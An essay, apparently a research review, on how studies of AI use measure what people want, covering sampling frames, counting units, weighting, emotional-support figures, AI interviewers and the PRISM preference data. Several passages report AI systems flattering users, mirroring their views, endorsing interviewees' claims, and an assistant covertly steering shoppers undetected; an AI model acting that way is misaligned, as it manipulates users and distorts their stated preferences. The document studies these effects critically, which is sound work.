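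The AI's answer matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and was within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. If both had chosen uniformly at random, these figures would have been about 17% and 44%. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, reached 0.48 for humility, the highest of the 19 values. The AI's answers therefore reflected something about the participants, but not accurately enough to replace the questionnaire.

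Some of the AI's worst errors came from assuming that participants didn't care about subjects they hadn't mentioned. One participant rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The AI gave it 2, on the grounds that he didn't really think about the subject, which had never come up in his chats. Another rated caring for nature 6, and the AI gave it 2. He had expected the AI to make the connection from his interest in meditation. The values missing from Claude's logs present the same problem, except that here the participants could point it out.

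After reading the AI's explanation, one participant decided that it was right and that he just didn't think about national security. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up his own answer because the explanation was fluent. The paper treats this as a case of people trusting an automated system too readily. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values.

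Participants' blind judgements are more informative. When they compared two charts of their values without being told which was the AI's, 75% chose the one based on their own questionnaire answers. Those answers weren't always accurate either, since one participant who preferred the AI's chart realised that she had misread some of the questions.

### Classifiers for shares, clusters for detail

Because of these problems, Anthropic advises counting with fixed categories and using clusters only for detail. A fixed category exists before the analysis begins, so people can label a test sample and estimate how often the classifier will be wrong. They can't do this in advance for a cluster, because the next run may not produce the same cluster.

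A team that wanted to know how many users ask for frank criticism could define that kind of request, label enough examples by hand to estimate a classifier's error rates, run the classifier on a random sample of conversations and correct the count for those errors. It could then cluster the flagged conversations to see whether people wanted criticism of their essays, business plans or code. If the essay cluster were only slightly larger than the one for business plans, the team should run the clustering again to check that the difference holds before building anything for students.

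## Whose wants are counted, and per person or per conversation?

Even if a classifier labelled every conversation correctly, its percentages would describe only the conversations in the sample. How well they reflect what people want depends on whose conversations could be sampled and whether each person counts once or once per conversation. Because studies can differ on both, published figures for emotional support could all be correct even though they range from under 1% to about a third.

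### Who can get into each sample

A *sampling frame* is the list or channel from which researchers draw a sample. People outside it can't appear in the results, however large the sample. ShareChat, the only sample in the table not yet discussed, contains 142,808 conversations that people published by creating a public link on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini or Claude (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *SHARECHAT*).

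| Sample | Who could enter | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Record | Members of YouGov's US panel aged 16 and over | People who are offline or don't join survey panels |
| The 81,000 interviews | Anyone with a Claude.ai account who accepted the invitation | People who don't use Claude or didn't want an interview |
| OpenAI's usage study | Logged-in users of ChatGPT's consumer plans | Business accounts, under-18s, people who had opted out of training |
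| Claude.ai samples, 2026 | Users of the Free, Pro and Max plans | Team, Enterprise and API customers |
| Claude Code sample, 2026 | Users of the same plans who had opted in to training | Business customers and everyone who had not opted in |
| WildChat | People who accepted free chatbot access in return for sharing their logs | People who used a chatbot elsewhere |
| ShareChat | People who published a chat | People who kept their chats to themselves |

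The Public Record comes closest to the general public, since it includes people who never use AI. But all its respondents had volunteered for YouGov's panel. Anthropic describes the survey as covering the internet population but weights it to census figures for all residents, so people who are online represent people who aren't.

Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to the interviews. Those interviewed had chosen Claude, found it useful enough to keep using, and then agreed to take part. Each step probably favoured people who like AI. Anthropic acknowledges that these were active users who had already found value in AI, and that Claude's users probably lean towards early adopters. Anthropic doesn't report in its main account of the study how many people it invited, so readers can't tell how selective the last step was.

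Log studies don't depend on volunteers in the same way, but they also leave out some conversations. In 2026, when Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude conversations, it excluded Team and Enterprise plans and the API, through which businesses build Claude into their own software. If a lawyer drafts contracts on her firm's account and asks about her insomnia on a personal one, such a sample could include only the conversations about insomnia. The samples therefore probably understate the share of Claude use that is for work and overstate the share that is personal. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the sample was also limited to people who let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, and their projects may well be less confidential than those of people who refuse.

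Researchers outside the companies often rely on public collections. WildChat contains about 3.2 million conversations from 1.8 million users, who all agreed to share their logs. Yan and colleagues point out that people who know they are being observed may behave more acceptably than usual. ShareChat avoids this problem because people decide to share a chat after it has happened, but they probably pick chats they consider appropriate or valuable. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. Letting people choose which chats to share seems to reduce toxic messages more than telling them they are being recorded, although WildChat's free access may also have attracted different users.

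Shared chats differ in subject too. Yan and colleagues sorted messages into the same 24 categories and seven topics as OpenAI's usage study. Writing made up 10.6% of messages in the shared ChatGPT conversations, compared with at least 24% in OpenAI's sample. Seeking information made up 34.2%, compared with at most 24%. A plausible reason is that people would rather share a surprising answer to a factual question than an awkward e-mail to their landlord. Some of the difference may come from the labelling, since Yan and colleagues used a different model, which matched human labels 82% of the time. Even so, a team that relied on ShareChat would probably underestimate how many people want help with writing.

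Yan and colleagues recommend using the two collections together because their biases differ. That works best when the biases point in opposite directions, but for private matters they probably point the same way, since someone who wants to talk through a divorce has good reason to avoid both public links and chatbots that publish their logs.

### One user, forty conversations

Suppose a chatbot has ten users. In one week, one of them has 40 conversations about code, and the other nine have two conversations each about other things. Coding accounts for 40 of the 58 conversations, or 69%, but only one user in ten wanted help with it. If each coding conversation has ten messages and each of the others has three, coding accounts for 400 of the 454 messages, or 88%.

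All three figures are correct but suit different purposes. A company deciding how many servers to buy should count messages. If it wants to know how many customers would miss the coding feature, it should count people.

We can also count people in more than one way. Suppose one of the nine light users had spent one of her two chats on code. Then 20% of users would have asked about code at least once. If we instead average the share of each person's chats that was about code, we get (100% + 50%) / 10, or 15%. The first method treats someone who tried coding once the same as someone who did it 40 times. The second gives each person the same total weight, divided among topics in proportion to their chats.

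Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples from about 130,000 ChatGPT users. One has 1.58 million messages and weights people by how many messages they sent. The other takes up to six messages from each person. The topic shares that journalists usually quote come from a separate sample with one message from each conversation, which also gives heavy users more weight.

A simpler remedy is to keep only one conversation per user. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) did this with a million conversations from March and April 2026, which left about 639,000. Users in the original sample therefore had an average of about 1.6 conversations each. Users with many conversations were still more likely to be included, because they were more likely to be sampled in the first place.

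To see how much this can matter, suppose a company samples 1% of conversations from a large population with the original invented mix, where a tenth of users have 40 coding chats and everyone else has two other chats. The chance that a user with *n* conversations appears at least once is:

1 − 0.99^n

Coders therefore have a 33% chance of appearing in the sample, compared with 2% for the others. Even when the company counts each sampled user once, coders make up about 65% of the users in its sample, close to their 69% share of conversations. If it sampled half of all conversations instead, the figure would be about 13%, close to the true 10%. Counting each user once therefore corrects for heavy use only if the sample includes a large part of each person's conversations.

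The same arithmetic weakens a check in Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations. Anthropic found an average of no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any of the main emotional categories, and concluded that a small number of power users had not driven its results. That is fair for the sample, and Anthropic adds that such users may still exist. But if it had sampled 1% of conversations, the average would have been about 1.15 even if every user in a category had had 29 such conversations during the study's 13 days. The low average is therefore weak evidence of how many people accounted for all the emotional conversations on Claude.

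### What weighting can and cannot repair

Weighting can correct some differences between a survey's sample and the population. The simplest weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If graduates are 40% of the population but 60% of respondents, each graduate gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67, and everyone else gets 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5. Suppose 20% of the graduates and 40% of the others hope AI will help with loneliness. The unweighted result is 28% and the weighted result is 32%. The weighted result is right if, in both groups, the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

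Enthusiasm for AI can break that condition. Suppose half the people at every education level are enthusiastic about AI, and 60% of enthusiasts want an AI companion, compared with 20% of other people. The true figure is 40%. If enthusiasts are more willing to take a survey about AI and make up 80% of respondents, the survey estimate will be (0.8 × 60%) + (0.2 × 20%), or 52%. Weighting by education won't correct this, because an enthusiastic graduate and an indifferent graduate get the same weight.

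To correct the result, researchers would have to measure enthusiasm in the survey and know its true level in the population, which the census doesn't record. They could use an estimate from a survey that recruits people at randomly chosen addresses, but any error in that estimate would carry over to the corrected result, and enthusiasts may be more likely to answer those surveys too.

Self-selection probably does limited damage to the Public Record's results. Among people who use AI daily at work, 46% worried about becoming mentally dependent on it, compared with 62% of those who never use it at work. If the panel contained ten percentage points too many daily users and ten too few non-users, the national figure for this worry would be 1.6 points too low. That is nearly three times the official margin of error of 0.6 points, but it would hardly change the ranking of Americans' fears. The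 ranking would change much only if self-selection were far stronger or affected answers in ways unrelated to AI use.

Weighting couldn't make the 81,000 interviews represent the general public, because only Claude users were interviewed. It could help them represent Claude's users. For example, personal transformation was the main want of 19% of interviewees in East Asia but 13.7% overall, and about 10,000 of the 80,508 interviewees were in East Asia. If 30% of Claude's users lived there, weighting by region would raise the overall figure to about 15%. But account records don't show how people feel about confiding in an AI, so weighting by those records can't correct for it. An invitation to discuss one's hopes and fears with Claude probably appeals most to people who already do something similar, which would inflate any figure for emotional support.

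### Emotional support by every method

The highest figures come from surveys that asked people directly. In Gallup's online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). In an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, more than a third of young people said they had an AI companion (Crossmap News, 2026, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*). The two results support each other, but the surveys used very similar methods.

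The log studies give much lower figures. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations were "affective", meaning people were talking to Claude about their own lives because of an emotional or psychological need. This includes coaching, counselling, relationship advice, companionship and romantic roleplay. The table compares this figure with those from the interviews, OpenAI's study and Anthropic's newer study of personal guidance.

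| Source of the figure | What counted | Share | Unit of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup survey, ages 15 to 22 | Had used AI as a companion | 33% | People |
| Claude interviews | Discussed emotional support as a benefit of AI | 16% | People |
| Claude interviews | Had experienced or witnessed that benefit | 13% | People |
| Claude interviews | Emotional support was the main way AI had delivered | 6.1% | People |
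| Claude interviews | Mainly wanted help with mental health | about 2.9% | People |
| Claude logs, 2026 | Asked what to do in their personal life | about 6% | Users, one conversation each |
| Claude logs, 2025 | Affective conversation of any kind | 2.9% | Conversations |
| Claude logs, 2025 | Companionship or roleplay | under 0.5% | Conversations |
| ChatGPT logs, 2024–2025 | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | Messages |
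| ChatGPT logs, 2024–2025 | Games and roleplay | 0.4% | Messages |

The four interview figures describe the same people and use the same unit, so they differ only in definition, yet the highest is more than five times the lowest. The lowest, 2.9%, counts only people who mainly wanted personal transformation (13.7% of the total) and specifically wanted support with mental health (21% of that group). The highest, 16%, counts anyone who discussed emotional support as a benefit at any point. Someone who wished for help with a business and later mentioned that AI had comforted them after a death would count towards the 16% but not the 2.9%.

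Even the figures for experience include use by people other than the interviewee. One person Anthropic quotes under emotional support was talking about their mother, who saw AI as a friend.

The logs raise similar problems, because Anthropic's 2.9% and OpenAI's 1.9% cover different kinds of use. In the instructions that Yan and colleagues published for their version of OpenAI's scheme, asking what to do for a tenth wedding anniversary counts as relationships and personal reflection, tips for reducing stress count as fitness and beauty, and "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" counts as games. Anthropic's figure includes coaching for personal growth and can include romantic roleplay, so the closeness of the two figures may be partly coincidence. It is certainly a coincidence that Anthropic's interviews and its 2025 logs both produced 2.9%, because the interview figure is a share of people,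 based on what they wanted, and the log figure is a share of conversations that took place.

Anthropic also left some emotional conversations out of its 2.9%, such as those about interpreting dreams. To check its coverage, it removed requests to create content and had Claude separately identify emotionally significant conversations among the rest. Of the conversations identified, 14% fell outside the affective categories. Adding them all would raise the 2.9% to at most about 3.4%, so these exclusions can't explain much of the gap with the surveys.

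We also can't conclude from the 6% figure in 2026 that emotional use of Claude had doubled in a year. That figure covers people asking what they should do in their personal lives, including questions such as "should I take this job?". Careers accounted for 26% of these conversations, personal finance for 11%, and relationships for 12%, or about 0.7% of all users in the sample. The two studies also used different units.

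Counting people instead of conversations could explain a large part of the gap between Gallup's 33% and the logs. Suppose 100 users have 20 conversations each, and 2.9% of the 2,000 conversations, or 58, are affective. Those 58 could all come from three users, or from 58 users with one each. The 2025 study did not analyse individual users, so we can't tell from it which is closer to the truth. A survey question about whether someone has used AI in a certain way also covers a longer period than the 13 days of logs.

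The difference in units is a less convincing explanation for the companionship figures. At under 0.5%, fewer than ten of the 2,000 conversations would involve companionship, so fewer than ten people would have had one. For a third of users to have had even one, the average user would need more than 66 conversations. That is possible over a year or two, but differences in population probably matter more. Gallup asked about AI in general, so its 33% can include people who use companionship apps and have never used Claude. Anthropic did not design Claude for companionship and trains it to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, which made up less than 0.1% of conversations. Gallup's respondents also included 15- to 17-year-olds, whom neither company's figures are meant to cover.

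But youth can't be the whole explanation. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) describes 27% of American adults who use the internet as having significant emotional or social involvement with AI. That category is broader than having a companion, but the figure is still far higher than any in the logs.

Therapy and reducing loneliness came last among Americans' hopes for AI in the Public Record, but this can be consistent with these surveys because respondents could pick only three hopes. Someone who talks to an AI companion every night may still have picked curing cancer, helping disabled people and making life easier. The low ranking is good evidence that few Americans see emotional support as one of the most important things AI could do, but not evidence about how many use AI for it or would like to.

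Sampling people who write about their use of AI can give the opposite impression. Chatterji and colleagues mention a 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders that put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI, but they think it was unrepresentative because it drew on Reddit, Quora and online articles. They are probably right, since people are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a breakup than about one that tidied a spreadsheet.

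The hardest gap to explain is between the 33% of Gallup's respondents who had used AI as a companion and the 13% of people interviewed by Claude who had experienced or witnessed emotional support from it. Both figures are shares of people, so a difference in units doesn't explain the gap. Self-selection should, if anything, have raised the interview figure, because people who confide in Claude were probably more willing to be interviewed by it. Gallup's figure may be higher because of its respondents' age, their use of companion apps, and the fact that Gallup asked directly, while Claude's interviewees had to bring up the subject themselves.

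Some of Gallup's respondents may also have used "companionship" to mean something quite minor. Gault reports that almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% of those in Poland, and that the most common rating in most countries was medium. None of the published figures separates these causes, so we don't know how much of the difference would remain if both groups had answered the same question.

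## How far does the model itself shape what users appear to want?

Anthropic used a version of Claude to ask 80,508 people what they wanted from AI, then used Claude to sort their answers. These people's own use of Claude had also helped to form their idea of what AI can do. Conversation logs have a similar problem, because whatever a user types after the first message is partly a reply to the model.

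A model can affect the results by asking the question, supplying the options, taking part in the conversation or coding the data. Researchers have studied the first of these most directly, though mainly in interviews about subjects other than AI.

### Asking the question

In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, the participant compared themselves once to the conductor of a symphony. The interviewer called this a powerful image and mentioned the conductor in five later messages, although the participant didn't use the word again during the interview. When the participant worried about AI overriding people's instructions, the interviewer replied that they would then no longer be the conductor and "the whole vision falls apart". Three months later, the participant wrote that they still wanted to be the conductor. The interviewer may have picked out something that mattered to the participant,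 or its repetition may have helped fix the idea in their mind.

In that exchange, the interviewer connected the participant's hope with their fear. Such prompting could partly explain Anthropic's finding that people who discuss a benefit of AI tend to discuss the matching harm. Anthropic argues that the pattern is too uneven to come only from asking about hopes first. It also points out that people who hoped for emotional support worried more about becoming dependent on it than about being denied it, although enthusiasts might be expected to defend the use they wanted. This is decent evidence against a simple order effect, but weaker evidence against an effect of the follow-up questions, which the interviewer adapted to each person.

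The interviewer's praise could also have influenced people. Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, warn that encouragement can bias an interview by signalling approval, and they told their own chatbot to acknowledge answers neutrally. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, distinguish praising a contribution from endorsing a claim. Their voice interviewer, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, questioned 15 students about AI tools and often did both in the same turn. It told one student that her examples were great, which might encourage anyone to go on, and added that AI could improve accuracy in some fields, an opinion she hadn't expressed.

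Anthropic's interviewer did this too. When a participant said that protecting vulnerable users was more a matter of cultural change than of product design, the interviewer told them they were right about the cultural change. An interviewer working for a company that makes such products should probably not have given an opinion on that point.

Experiments give a better idea of how much the interviewer matters. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to text-chat interviews with either a trained person or a small language model. Both used the same interview guide about seeking help with one's studies. The model asked 31 questions on average and the human interviewers 14, partly because the model took three seconds to produce a follow-up and a person took 39. Students typed 65% more in total to the model. They typed less per answer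 (112 characters against 150), though this difference could be due to chance. Answers were about equally specific, but the study was too small to rule out an advantage of 0.7 points on a five-point scale for the human interviewers.

Five of the 20 students interviewed by the model skipped questions, while none of the 21 interviewed by a person did. Guven and colleagues can't tell whether the five skipped questions because refusing a machine feels less rude or because its many follow-ups became tedious. Either way, even a long AI interview can miss answers that a human interviewer would have got.

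Follow-up questions seem to bring out more wants. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked homeowners about replacing windows and doors. They randomly assigned people to an AI interviewer or to fixed questions, and separately recruited a smaller group for professional human interviewers. Participants spoke an average of 609 words with the fixed questions, 952 with the AI and 1,404 with the professionals. Samples of 24 interviews yielded about 110 distinct customer needs with either the AI or the professionals, and about 76 with the fixed questions.

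Deng and colleagues then gave each person's answers to another language model, which predicted how that person would rate some advertisements. Accuracy was 0.743 with the AI interviews and 0.742 with the fixed questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The additional needs may have been real but irrelevant to the advertisements, or people may have come up with them because the interviewer kept asking. These results can hardly show which, since predictions from little more than demographic details already scored about 0.73.

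The clearest evidence that an interview can change people's answers comes from politics. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) questioned 2,243 people about immigration and tariffs. Some discussed each issue with an AI interviewer before answering a multiple-choice question about it. They were 0.35 points more favourable, on a seven-point scale, to letting undocumented immigrants stay than those who had not discussed it first, but their answers on tariffs showed no such shift. The interviewer had instructions not to ask leading questions. However, after the interview the multiple-choice question also had a new introduction, which asked people to summarise their view now that they had thought the issue through, so the interview may not explain the whole shift.

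Other participants answered the multiple-choice question first, then discussed it with the AI, and answered it again later in the survey. They were 13 percentage points more likely to change their answer on immigration than people who had no follow-up. People who only typed a reply to a fixed "why" question were 6 points more likely to change theirs, so nearly half of the effect may come simply from having to give reasons.

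The order of the questions also affected which reasons people gave. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they had picked an answer before the interview, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if the interview came first. Anthropic's interviewer began by asking what people had last used a chatbot for, which could also have brought some wishes to mind before others.

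It is less clear whether people are more open with a model than with a person. Of Jacobsen and colleagues' 64 participants, 14 found it easier to open up to a chatbot, six preferred a person and 44 saw little difference. Five of Zhang and colleagues' 15 students felt more comfortable or more willing to share, but one said they hadn't felt the need to elaborate. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, found that participants revealed too much personal information in chatbot interviews about a sensitive topic. It compared ways of letting them edit their transcripts, so it doesn't show that they would have told a human interviewer less.

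Anthropic's interviewer discouraged some disclosure by asking people in its opening message not to share anything private, such as health details. The participant in *anthropic research subject #80,508* described a period of distress that a chatbot had made worse, but only at the end, when the interviewer asked if there was anything to add. Other people may have followed the instruction and left out such experiences, which would make the interviews' figures for mental health support too low.

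### Supplying the options

Users can choose only among answers that models produce. If both answers in a side-by-side vote open with a compliment, the vote can show which answer a user prefers, but not whether she would have preferred one without a compliment. Collecting more votes doesn't help unless some model leaves the compliment out.

People may also stop asking for things that models do badly. Suppose 100 people want weekly help with meal plans and another 100 want weekly help with legal letters, and everyone gives up after one bad result. If the model succeeds with 95% of meal plans and 60% of letters, the number still asking in the fifth week will be:

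- meal plans: 100 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 81
- legal letters: 100 × 0.60⁴ ≈ 13

The log would show six times as many requests for meal plans, although equally many people wanted each kind of help.

Real requests change when models improve, as they did when ChatGPT got better at making images. But that improvement was unusually easy to notice, because anyone can see when a chatbot's pictures get better. If a new model became better at writing legal letters, the 87 people who had given up might take months to find out, and their return would look like a slow change in taste.

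Some people keep using AI after it fails them. Nearly half of the lawyers in the December interviews had experienced AI's unreliability themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of better decisions with its help. This is limited evidence, because people who had stopped using Claude altogether were unlikely to take part.

Companies also deliberately restrict what their models offer. About 5% of people who mainly wanted personal transformation, or 0.7% of all interviewees, wanted a romantic connection with AI. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic roleplay, so its share of the logs, which is tiny, would probably be low even if many more people wanted it.

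Users can also adapt how they ask. The participant in *anthropic research subject #80,508* sometimes felt that a long prompt had taken them further from what they wanted. They told the interviewer they disliked this because they wanted careful thought to produce better results. If they switched to short prompts anyway, a researcher reading only their logs might conclude that they valued speed.

### Taking part in the conversation

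Huang and colleagues measured how often Claude and the user expressed the same value in a conversation, which they call "mirroring". This happened in 20.1% of the conversations where Claude supported a value the user had expressed, 15.3% of those where it reframed the user's concern, and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues suggest further research into whether mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy.

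The large gap between support and resistance results partly from how the categories are defined. If Claude expresses the same value as the user, a classifier will usually count that as support, while strong resistance generally means promoting a different value. Some matches are coincidences. Claude expressed clarity in 16.6% of all subjective conversations, so it would match about a sixth of the users who valued clarity even if it ignored what they valued. Huang and colleagues' adjusted residuals show that many matches are more common than chance would produce, but they don't show who influenced whom.

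Huang and colleagues didn't record whether the user or Claude expressed a value first. They generally assume that Claude's values depend on the user's more than the reverse, because the user speaks first and Claude is there to help. This is plausible for the opening request. Later in the conversation, however, Claude might suggest that a cover letter should sound authentic and the user might agree, so authenticity would be labelled as a value of both. It may also be that neither influenced the other, because people tend to want authenticity in cover letters and Claude tends to recommend it.

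The Oxford group's early results raise the same problem. Anthropic reports that in conversations from April and May 2026, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warmer, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Warmth may cheer people up, but Claude may also respond warmly to people who are already cheerful. The subject could affect both, since someone planning a birthday party is likely to be in a better mood than someone whose website has just crashed. Claude also rated both sides of each conversation, so a generally friendly tone might have raised both ratings.

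A want can be genuine even if the model influenced it. The Stanford group found that friction with Claude was often productive, because seeing its attempt at a task pushed people to clarify what they meant. A user who learns from a flowery first draft that she prefers plain prose really does want plain prose, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that she had that preference before the conversation.

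To find out whether a model has changed someone's mind, researchers have to vary what the model does. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, gave people a choice between two products and a GPT-4-based shopping assistant with instructions to steer them subtly towards one of the products, which differed between groups. About 36% of people would have switched products if the assistant had steered them the other way, and 39% didn't notice any steering. The effect was still significant among those who did notice. A log of these chats would have recorded many preferences that depended on the assistant's instructions. However, the purchases were hypothetical, and assistants don't usually have instructions to promote a product.

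People probably hold some wants about AI more firmly than a preference between two products they have just encountered. Someone who has always hated flattery may be hard to sway, while someone deciding for the first time how an AI agent should handle her e-mail may accept whatever the agent suggests. Werner and colleagues didn't measure either kind of want.

Users can also influence models. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 assistants in conversations with simulated users. Most of those that seemed to hold a position when asked directly mirrored the user after sustained argument. A model as agreeable as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 could therefore make users and assistants look more alike in the logs without any change in what users wanted.

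### Coding the result

Studies that use Claude to analyse Claude's conversations are open to the objection that the model is both part of what they study and the tool they study it with. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour because its training emphasises helpfulness, but reply that it may also label its own values more accurately because it may better understand the principles behind them. Their prompts didn't mention that the assistant was Claude, though they admit that this was often recognisable. They chose Claude for scale and privacy, and tried to limit bias through their prompts and human checks.

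Their reply is reasonable for Claude's values but doesn't help much with users' values, because Claude's training gives it no special insight into its users. Six of the ten most common user values (authenticity, efficiency, clarity, professionalism, thoroughness and accuracy) are also among Claude's ten most common. The overlap could come from mirroring or from the tasks people bring to Claude. It would also appear if the labelling model tended to use the same terms for both users' and Claude's values.

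In the December interviews, Claude's errors as interviewer and as classifier could reinforce each other. Suppose Claude tends to interpret a wish for faster e-mail as a wish for more free time. It might ask about free time in the interview, get a polite yes, and then classify free time as the person's main want. A classifier without this tendency would be more likely to notice that the person had asked for faster e-mail and only agreed when asked about free time.

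Deng and colleagues' study also used models from one company, OpenAI, both to conduct the AI interviews (GPT-5.1) and to judge how many themes each participant had covered (GPT-4o). By GPT-4o's count, the AI interviews covered more themes than the professionals' interviews in three of four sections. But it scored only the participants' own speech, so ideas that appeared only in the interviewer's questions didn't count.

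Models also make coding errors unrelated to any bias in favour of other models. Austin and colleagues asked one to summarise people's reasons for supporting legal status for undocumented immigrants and to estimate how common each reason was. In one summary, it rated family and humanitarian concerns as "high" and the lack of a criminal record as "medium". When a model labelled the answers one by one, the share was 13.5% for family and humanitarian concerns and 48.6% for the lack of a criminal record. The individual labels were much better, and the researchers found only four clear errors in the 300 they checked. A claim in a summary that "many users want" something is therefore weaker evidence than a count, even if the same model produced both.

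A model's judgements about what users wanted are harder to test than its estimates of how long tasks take, because nobody has an independent record to check them against. METR had Claude estimate how long programming tasks would take without AI, and found that the estimates correlated with the times developers had taken in an earlier study.

### Tests that would separate these influences

To measure the effect of the interviewer, Anthropic could invite users to take part and randomly assign those who accept to Claude, another company's model, a person or a written form. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) is a partial precedent. It used five AI interviewers on three topics, including the use of generative AI at work, with 30 people for each combination. That is too few to compare what share of people want each thing. Researchers would need about 860 people per interviewer to have an 80% chance of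 detecting a difference between 14% and 19%. Anthropic interviewed over 80,000 people in a week, so it could easily manage this with AI interviewers, though human ones would be expensive.

A second model should then code all the interviews as well. Suppose the share of people who mainly want free time comes out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Coded by Claude | Coded by another model |
|---|---|---|
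| Interviewed by Claude | 20% | 14% |
| Interviewed by another model | 13% | 10% |

Using Claude only as the interviewer raises the figure from 10% to 14%, and using it only as the coder raises it to 13%. Using it for both raises it to 20%, three points more than if the two effects were independent, as the objection about a single model predicts. If all four figures were equal, the objection would be much weaker, but it would still apply because models from different companies learn from similar text and may share the same mistakes. People should therefore code some of the interviews too, without knowing who conducted them.

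For conversation logs, researchers could extract values from only the user's first message, before the model has replied. If authenticity were as common there as in whole conversations, Claude's replies could hardly be the main reason authenticity tops the list. A lower figure would be harder to interpret, since people often discover what they dislike by reading a draft, and a first message gives them less room to mention anything. Earlier conversations can also influence the first message. Comparing new users with experienced ones would give some idea of how much, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

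The order of messages could show whether users mention a value before or after Claude does, but a user who mentions it after Claude might have done so anyway. To test whether warmth makes people more positive, a company could randomly give some users a warmer version of its assistant and have a classifier rate the users' messages with the assistant's replies removed.

An experiment could show how much a model's abilities affect what users ask for. A company releasing a model that is better at legal letters could give it to a random group of users first and see whether they start asking for more letters than everyone else. If the company had also asked both groups beforehand whether they wanted such help, it could check whether the new requests came mainly from people who had said yes. If they came mostly from people who had said no, the new model may have given them the idea.

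## Do the methods agree when applied to the same people?

A survey of Americans and a study of Claude's logs may disagree only because they cover different people. Researchers can rule this out by applying more than one method to the same people. Several have recently done so, mostly by comparing what people say they want with the answers or options they prefer. The two usually match only weakly, partly because of how researchers measure them.

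### PRISM: a survey followed by ratings

Much of this work relies on PRISM, a dataset from November and December 2023. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, first surveyed 1,500 people. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important it was to them that an AI write well and be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on.

Most participants then had about six short conversations, some on any subject they liked and others on their values or a controversial issue. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". After each conversation, they rated how well their favourite answer had done on the attributes from the survey, and how much each attribute had mattered to their choice.

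These reasons correlated only weakly with the priorities people had stated in the survey, but the survey didn't separate people much. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89, so nearly everyone had rated them very important.

Kirk and colleagues call the ratings "contextual" preferences, because economists need further assumptions before they can infer a revealed preference from a choice. This caution is reasonable because participants could rate only the answers they got, and the researchers had told the models to keep those answers to 50 words or fewer.

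### How a stated priority could show up in ratings

Chen, Zheng and Zhu published the most detailed comparison of the two halves of PRISM in October 2026. Because so many people had rated everything as important, the researchers used each person's *relative priority* for an attribute, which is how many standard deviations its score is above or below that person's own average. If someone's seven scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, a 95 for creativity is a relative priority of 1.5.

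They then estimated which features of an answer went with a higher rating. With a single feature, their equation would be:

rating = conversation baseline + weight × feature + model effect + position effect

The real equation has twelve features, each with its own weight. The baseline absorbs anything that affects all the answers in a conversation equally, such as a generous rater or an easy question, so only differences between answers to the same prompt affect the weights.

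If people reward what they say matters to them, the weights should depend on their priorities:

weight = β + γ × relative priority

β is the weight for someone who gives the attribute average priority, and γ is how much that weight changes when their relative priority is one point higher. If people's priorities had nothing to do with their ratings, γ would be about zero. The researchers used an answer's relevance to the prompt as a stand-in for helpfulness, and found a β of about 3.7 and a γ of about 0.7. An answer that was one standard deviation more relevant would get 3.7 extra points from someone with an average priority for helpfulness, and 4.4 from someone whose relative priority was 1. This γ could still be due to chance, since the researchers tested seven attributes.

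### Three measures, three results

The test requires a measure of how factual, creative or safe each answer is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried three, and averaged γ over the seven attributes for each:

| Measure | What it would be for factuality | Average γ |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | All twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict whether people find an answer factual | 0.33 |
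| Aggregate profile | How factual other participants found the chosen answers of the model that wrote this one | 0.85 |

Stated priorities made no difference to ratings on average when the analysis used text proxies, but they did when it used the aggregate profiles. For example, someone who cared especially about creativity tended to give higher ratings to models that other people found creative.

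The proxies were crude. The proxy for factuality was a count of numbers and names, but an answer can be full of these and still be wrong, and the count had almost no relation to how factual participants found an answer. The proxy for safety, a count of cautionary phrases, had no relation to how safe the answer seemed. A researcher with only these proxies might well have concluded that people don't know what they want, when the proxies just didn't capture what people had in mind.

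The 0.85 does not conclusively show self-knowledge either. A profile averages many people's scores, which removes much of the random error, so it might have beaten the proxies partly because it was less noisy. The profiles also overlap heavily, because models that did well on one attribute usually did well on the rest (average correlation 0.92).

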